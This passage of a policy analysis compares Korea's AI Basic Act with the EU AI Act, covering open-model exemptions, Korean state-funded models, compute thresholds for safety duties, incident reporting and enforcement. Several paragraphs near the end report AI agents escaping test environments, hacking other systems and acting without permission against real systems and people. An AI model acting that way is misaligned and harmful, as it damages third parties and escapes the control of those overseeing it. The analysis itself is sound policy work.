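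The EU also exempts providers of open models from some obligations. To qualify, a provider must license the model so that anyone can access, use, modify and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. Under Article 53, the provider then does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. Under Article 54, it does not have to appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemptions do not apply to models that pose systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. These are the terms adopted in 2024; White & Case note that the EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

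| Foreign developer | AI developer in Korea? | Representative in Korea? | Representative in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company selling API access | Yes | If it meets any decree condition | Yes |
| Large company publishing free weights | Probably | Yes, if total revenue reaches 1 trillion won | No, if the licence qualifies and there is no systemic risk |
| Small lab publishing free weights | Disputed | Probably not | No, on the same terms |

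The EU rule is clearer for developers, but companies that build on open models lose the information package and have to rely on what the provider has published. This is reasonable for the weights and architecture, which they can examine themselves, but works less well for training data, where they get only a summary.

### Korea's own open models

The Korean government is funding domestic open models. MSIT's independent AI foundation model project gives selected teams computing power and data, and eliminates some through evaluations every six months until 2027. The ministry said in August 2026 that the four remaining teams had open-sourced the models they developed in the first half of the year. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) lists these models as Motif-3 from Motif Technologies, K-EXAONE 2.0 from LG AI Research, A.X K2 from SK Telecom and Solar Open2 250B from Upstage.

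The ministry's description implies that the weights are available, but the announcement does not name the licences. Shin & Kim advise foreign partners to check what each licence allows on commercial use, redistribution and derived models. These terms could matter more in Europe than in Korea, because a developer whose licence bans commercial use would lose the EU exemption, while the Korean definition of a developer does not depend on the licence.

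Suppose a Korean start-up builds a travel chatbot on Upstage's Solar Open2. Upstage, as a company in the AI business, is an AI developer on any likely reading of the law. It must check whether its model is high-impact, and it has the Article 32 safety duties only if the model exceeds the compute threshold. The start-up is an AI-using operator and must give notice and label the output. If the start-up turns the model into a hiring tool and sells it to employers, it probably becomes the developer of that tool and takes on the high-impact duties. Upstage would not acquire those duties just because someone used its model this way.

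The start-up would then have to explain the tool's results and outline its training data, and the state project helps a little with this. Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026) describes how the government opened 29 training datasets in August that the project's original five teams had built. The government estimates that they contain about 1.56 trillion tokens (pieces of text or other data), and they include data for testing a model's safety. But they come from the first stage of the project, and a start-up would still need Upstage to tell it what else went into Solar Open2.

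Korean models may not replace foreign ones soon. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told lawmakers in October that the project's third stage aims to come close to the open models in use worldwide (서 and 안, 2026, *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*). Until then, many start-ups will have good reason to choose a foreign open model. Their duties would be the same as with a Korean model, but if the foreign model turned out to be faulty, the ministry might have no developer in Korea to question.

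## The most powerful models under Korean and EU rules

Article 32 is the closest the Act comes to a rule for foundation models. Its safety duties depend largely on how much computing power was used to train an AI system, whereas most of the Act's other duties depend on what the system produces or where people use it. The EU's comparable threshold is ten times lower, and the EU also places basic duties on developers below it.

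### When Article 32 applies

Summaries of the Act often mention only the compute threshold. According to BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a submission to the ministry, an AI system must meet all three of these conditions in the decree:

- cumulative training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- use of the most advanced AI technology
- a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights

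A company above the compute threshold can therefore still argue that its system poses no such risk. Article 32 imposes no duties on companies below the threshold, however dangerous their systems are.

The figure of 10²⁶ follows a US national security memorandum, according to Asia Business Daily. It counts total operations, though Min gives it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. The EU law looks at how people use AI and also sets a technical threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* leaves out this EU threshold when it contrasts Korea's technical threshold with the EU law's focus on use.

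### How large a model has to be

A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

During training, the computer does about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold but less than half of Korea's.

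| Example model | Training compute | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above Korea's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 500 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

These examples are "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. If the 500-billion-parameter model used 30 billion parameters per token, its training would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds.

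Upstage's Solar Open2 250B, a Korean model built with state support, has about 250 billion parameters, judging by its name. Even if the model used all of them for every token, Upstage would have needed about 67 trillion training tokens to reach Korea's 10²⁶ threshold, more than 40 times the number in the state project's open datasets. Upstage probably used other data too, but the model is unlikely to be near that threshold. On the same assumption, it would pass the EU's threshold at 6.7 trillion tokens, so a Korean developer could conceivably have systemic-risk duties in the EU but no Article 32 duties in Korea.

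Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the Korean standard in September 2025, though the government expected some to meet it soon. The ministry does not appear to have named one since. Developers have released much stronger models in that time, so some US models have probably passed the threshold, but few companies publish the training compute figures needed to confirm this.

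### Who has the safety duties

A company covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to MSIT. In Park's summary, these duties fall on developers. According to BSA, a draft ministerial notice also covers any AI business that brings a system within Article 32 by substantially modifying it.

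Under the draft, compute used for fine-tuning and data preparation counts towards the threshold, but companies may leave out operations that did not materially improve performance. BSA complains that the draft does not define a substantial modification or a material contribution, although companies routinely fine-tune models.

But few companies are likely to cross the threshold by accident. If a customer fine-tunes the 500-billion-parameter dense model on one billion tokens, this adds 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than 0.01% of the original compute. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the customer would have to train the model on another 18 trillion tokens, more than the developer originally used. Only a company whose model starts just below the threshold could cross it with a little more training.

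BSA's stronger point is that a company crossing the threshold by modifying another developer's model would have to assess risks from the original training without access to the training data or test results. The original developer, still below the threshold, would have no Article 32 duties. BSA proposes limiting the modifier's duties to risks that its own changes create. This would be fairer to the modifier, but it would leave nobody responsible under Article 32 for the risks in the original model.

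The draft notice also requires a company to report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it. The company has seven days from that report to describe its immediate response, and 15 days to submit a final report on the cause, the damage and how it will prevent a repeat.

BSA considers these deadlines too short and the definition of an incident too vague. Korea's constitution protects rights as varied as privacy, property and the choice of occupation, so companies might feel obliged to report minor errors. BSA would limit reporting to cases such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That would give companies a clearer test, but they might no longer have to report serious discrimination by an AI system.

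Other places allow more time. California generally gives developers 15 days and reserves its 24-hour deadline for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect next year, allows 72 hours, according to 김동원 of ZDNet Korea. BSA also cites the EU's 15-day limit in Article 73, but that article concerns high-risk systems, not foundation models.

The notice was still a draft in August 2026. BSA, which belongs to the ministry's study group, asked the ministry to wait until the group had reviewed Article 32, including whether compute is still the right criterion. The ministry published safety guidelines on the day the Act took effect, but they are not binding.

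### The EU's two tiers of duties

The EU's basic tier covers every provider of a GPAI model. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and copyright compliance among the duties. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model and its facilities from cyberattacks. Article 51 of the EU AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

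Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Chio, Song and colleagues explain in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서*, a guide from Korea's AI Safety Institute, that the code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all GPAI providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that does not use the code may find it harder to prove compliance. The guide's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Naver, LG, SK Telecom or Upstage.

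| Duty on the model's developer | EU | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All GPAI providers, with an open-model exemption | No general duty |
| Information for companies building on the model | All GPAI providers, with an open-model exemption | Only a duty to "endeavour" to cooperate over high-impact systems |
| Copyright policy and public training summary | All GPAI providers | No equivalent in Articles 31 to 36 |
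| Risk assessment and reduction | Systemic-risk models | Systems covered by Article 32 |
| Model evaluation | Systemic-risk models | No separate duty |
| Incident reports | Systemic-risk models | Systems covered by Article 32, under the draft notice |
| Cybersecurity of the model | Systemic-risk models | No separate duty |

The most important gap for Korean companies that build on purchased models is the lack of a general right to information. The EU gives companies that right even when they build on models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Korea's Article 32 would not help Korean companies even if the ministry lowered the article's threshold, because it requires developers to report to the ministry, not to their customers.

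The EU's 2026 amendment left the GPAI duties on schedule but postponed many of the rules on high-risk uses. 이나연 and 남혁우 report that the rules for AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. For now, a company that supplies the language model for a European lender's screening tool has duties under the EU AI Act, but the lender's high-risk duties have not yet begun. In Korea, the high-impact duties already apply, at least formally, but most model developers have little to do under the law.

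### How much force the rules have

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to investigate and fine GPAI providers. It can also evaluate their models and restrict market access, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. The maximum fine in Korea is about $21,000, and the grace period has generally suspended fines.

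The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters, which cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's October report *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the EU's fines will not deter this kind of accident, even though they are much larger than Korea's.

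### Whether to regulate models or their use

The main argument for regulating developers is that a model acquires its capabilities in training, and those capabilities carry over to every product built on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can generate sexual images of children. Whether it can do so depends on its training data and safety tuning. If only the companies building on the model had duties, hundreds of them might each have to work around a fault that the developer could correct once.

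Some incidents also happen before a developer's customers are involved. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. A law that covered only products and services would not apply to these incidents.

Australia is moving towards placing duties on developers partly for this reason. Its government said in September that OpenAI had told it about an AI agent breaking into a government website. 김동원 reports that the government now plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier AI companies that want to do business in Australia, but has not yet set the thresholds or timetable.

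*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that compute does not reliably predict risk. It proposes removing compute from Article 32 and having Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor their failures and publish the findings. The Korean edition, *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), adds that compute thresholds create more paperwork than accountability.

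DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, supports ITIF's objection by showing that a threshold set to catch the largest training runs can easily miss a capable model that took less compute. Prabhakar and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU hours for the model's main training run. Even if every chip had worked constantly at its peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would have been about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of Korea's threshold. By mid-2026, independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models.

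But removing compute from Article 32 would create another problem, because companies would find the remaining conditions, advanced technology and serious risk, much harder to check in advance. Compute works better as a first filter, as in the EU, where the Commission can add a model that the filter misses. Korea's other conditions can only narrow the group of models that meet the compute threshold. Testing deployed systems would also be useful, but it would come too late to prevent accidents during development.

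Schwab and colleagues summarise a different objection from Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy. He argues that countries without frontier developers have little power over the companies that build the strongest models. In his view, the EU AI Act has faltered, the US government will not accept outside limits on its AI industry, and these countries would do better to govern how people use AI.

His description of the EU fits the postponed high-risk rules better than the GPAI rules, which the Commission can now enforce. But Korea is a much smaller market and would struggle to make a US company change a model. It might do better to demand information. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving full documentation only to European customers. If so, Korean companies will not receive that documentation automatically, but a developer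 that has already prepared it for Europe could supply it in Korea with little extra work.

The EU code's safety measures may reach Korea without a Korean law. Iradukunda argues that developers will apply them worldwide because making a different model for each market is expensive. If so, a Korean duty to evaluate models would add little for models sold in Europe, but it would matter more for models that developers keep out of the EU.

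### What other countries without frontier developers do

Schwab and colleagues examined what such governments have adopted, reviewing laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They coded individual provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded confirmed gaps in the rules as findings.

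Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of the subjects, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model. Most of the evaluation bodies they found had no power to act on their results, a weakness that ITIF's plan for the Korean institute would need to avoid.

Korea's Article 32 is compatible with the study's finding about evaluation. The article is binding, but it requires companies to assess risks, which the study treats separately from evaluating a model. A company could assess how customers might misuse its system without testing it for dangerous capabilities. The finding therefore shows that the EU's rule for powerful models is more specific than Korea's, not that Korea has none.

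The study counts a jurisdiction as having a frontier developer only if a company based there has trained a model at the 10²⁶ level used in California's law. Korea uses the same figure for Article 32. Until a Korean company reaches it, the safety duties can in practice apply only to foreign developers. This partly supports CCIA's complaint that the threshold mainly affects US companies, although any threshold high enough to cover only the world's largest models would have the same effect today.

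### A bill to designate dangerous models

The government wants to manage the risks without slowing Korean developers. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls for Korea to slow down (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). He said that a country trying to catch up is in a completely different position from one that is ahead, but that Korea also needs "brakes" that work.

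Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other lawmakers introduced a bill on 3 August that would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present law contains only general rules on high-impact AI and does too little about high-risk models and cyber threats. They understate Article 32, which already covers some powerful systems, but the ministry cannot use that article against a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A power to designate models could close that gap, much as Article 51 does in the EU.

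The bill's effect on developers would depend on what "manage" means, since a duty to test a designated model would be very different from a power to block it. Korea would have to enforce either one against companies abroad. 안 reported that, as of 7 August, seven of the nine recent bills to amend the Act were before the science and ICT committee and two were in their public notice period. Kim's bill does not appear to have advanced further by early December.
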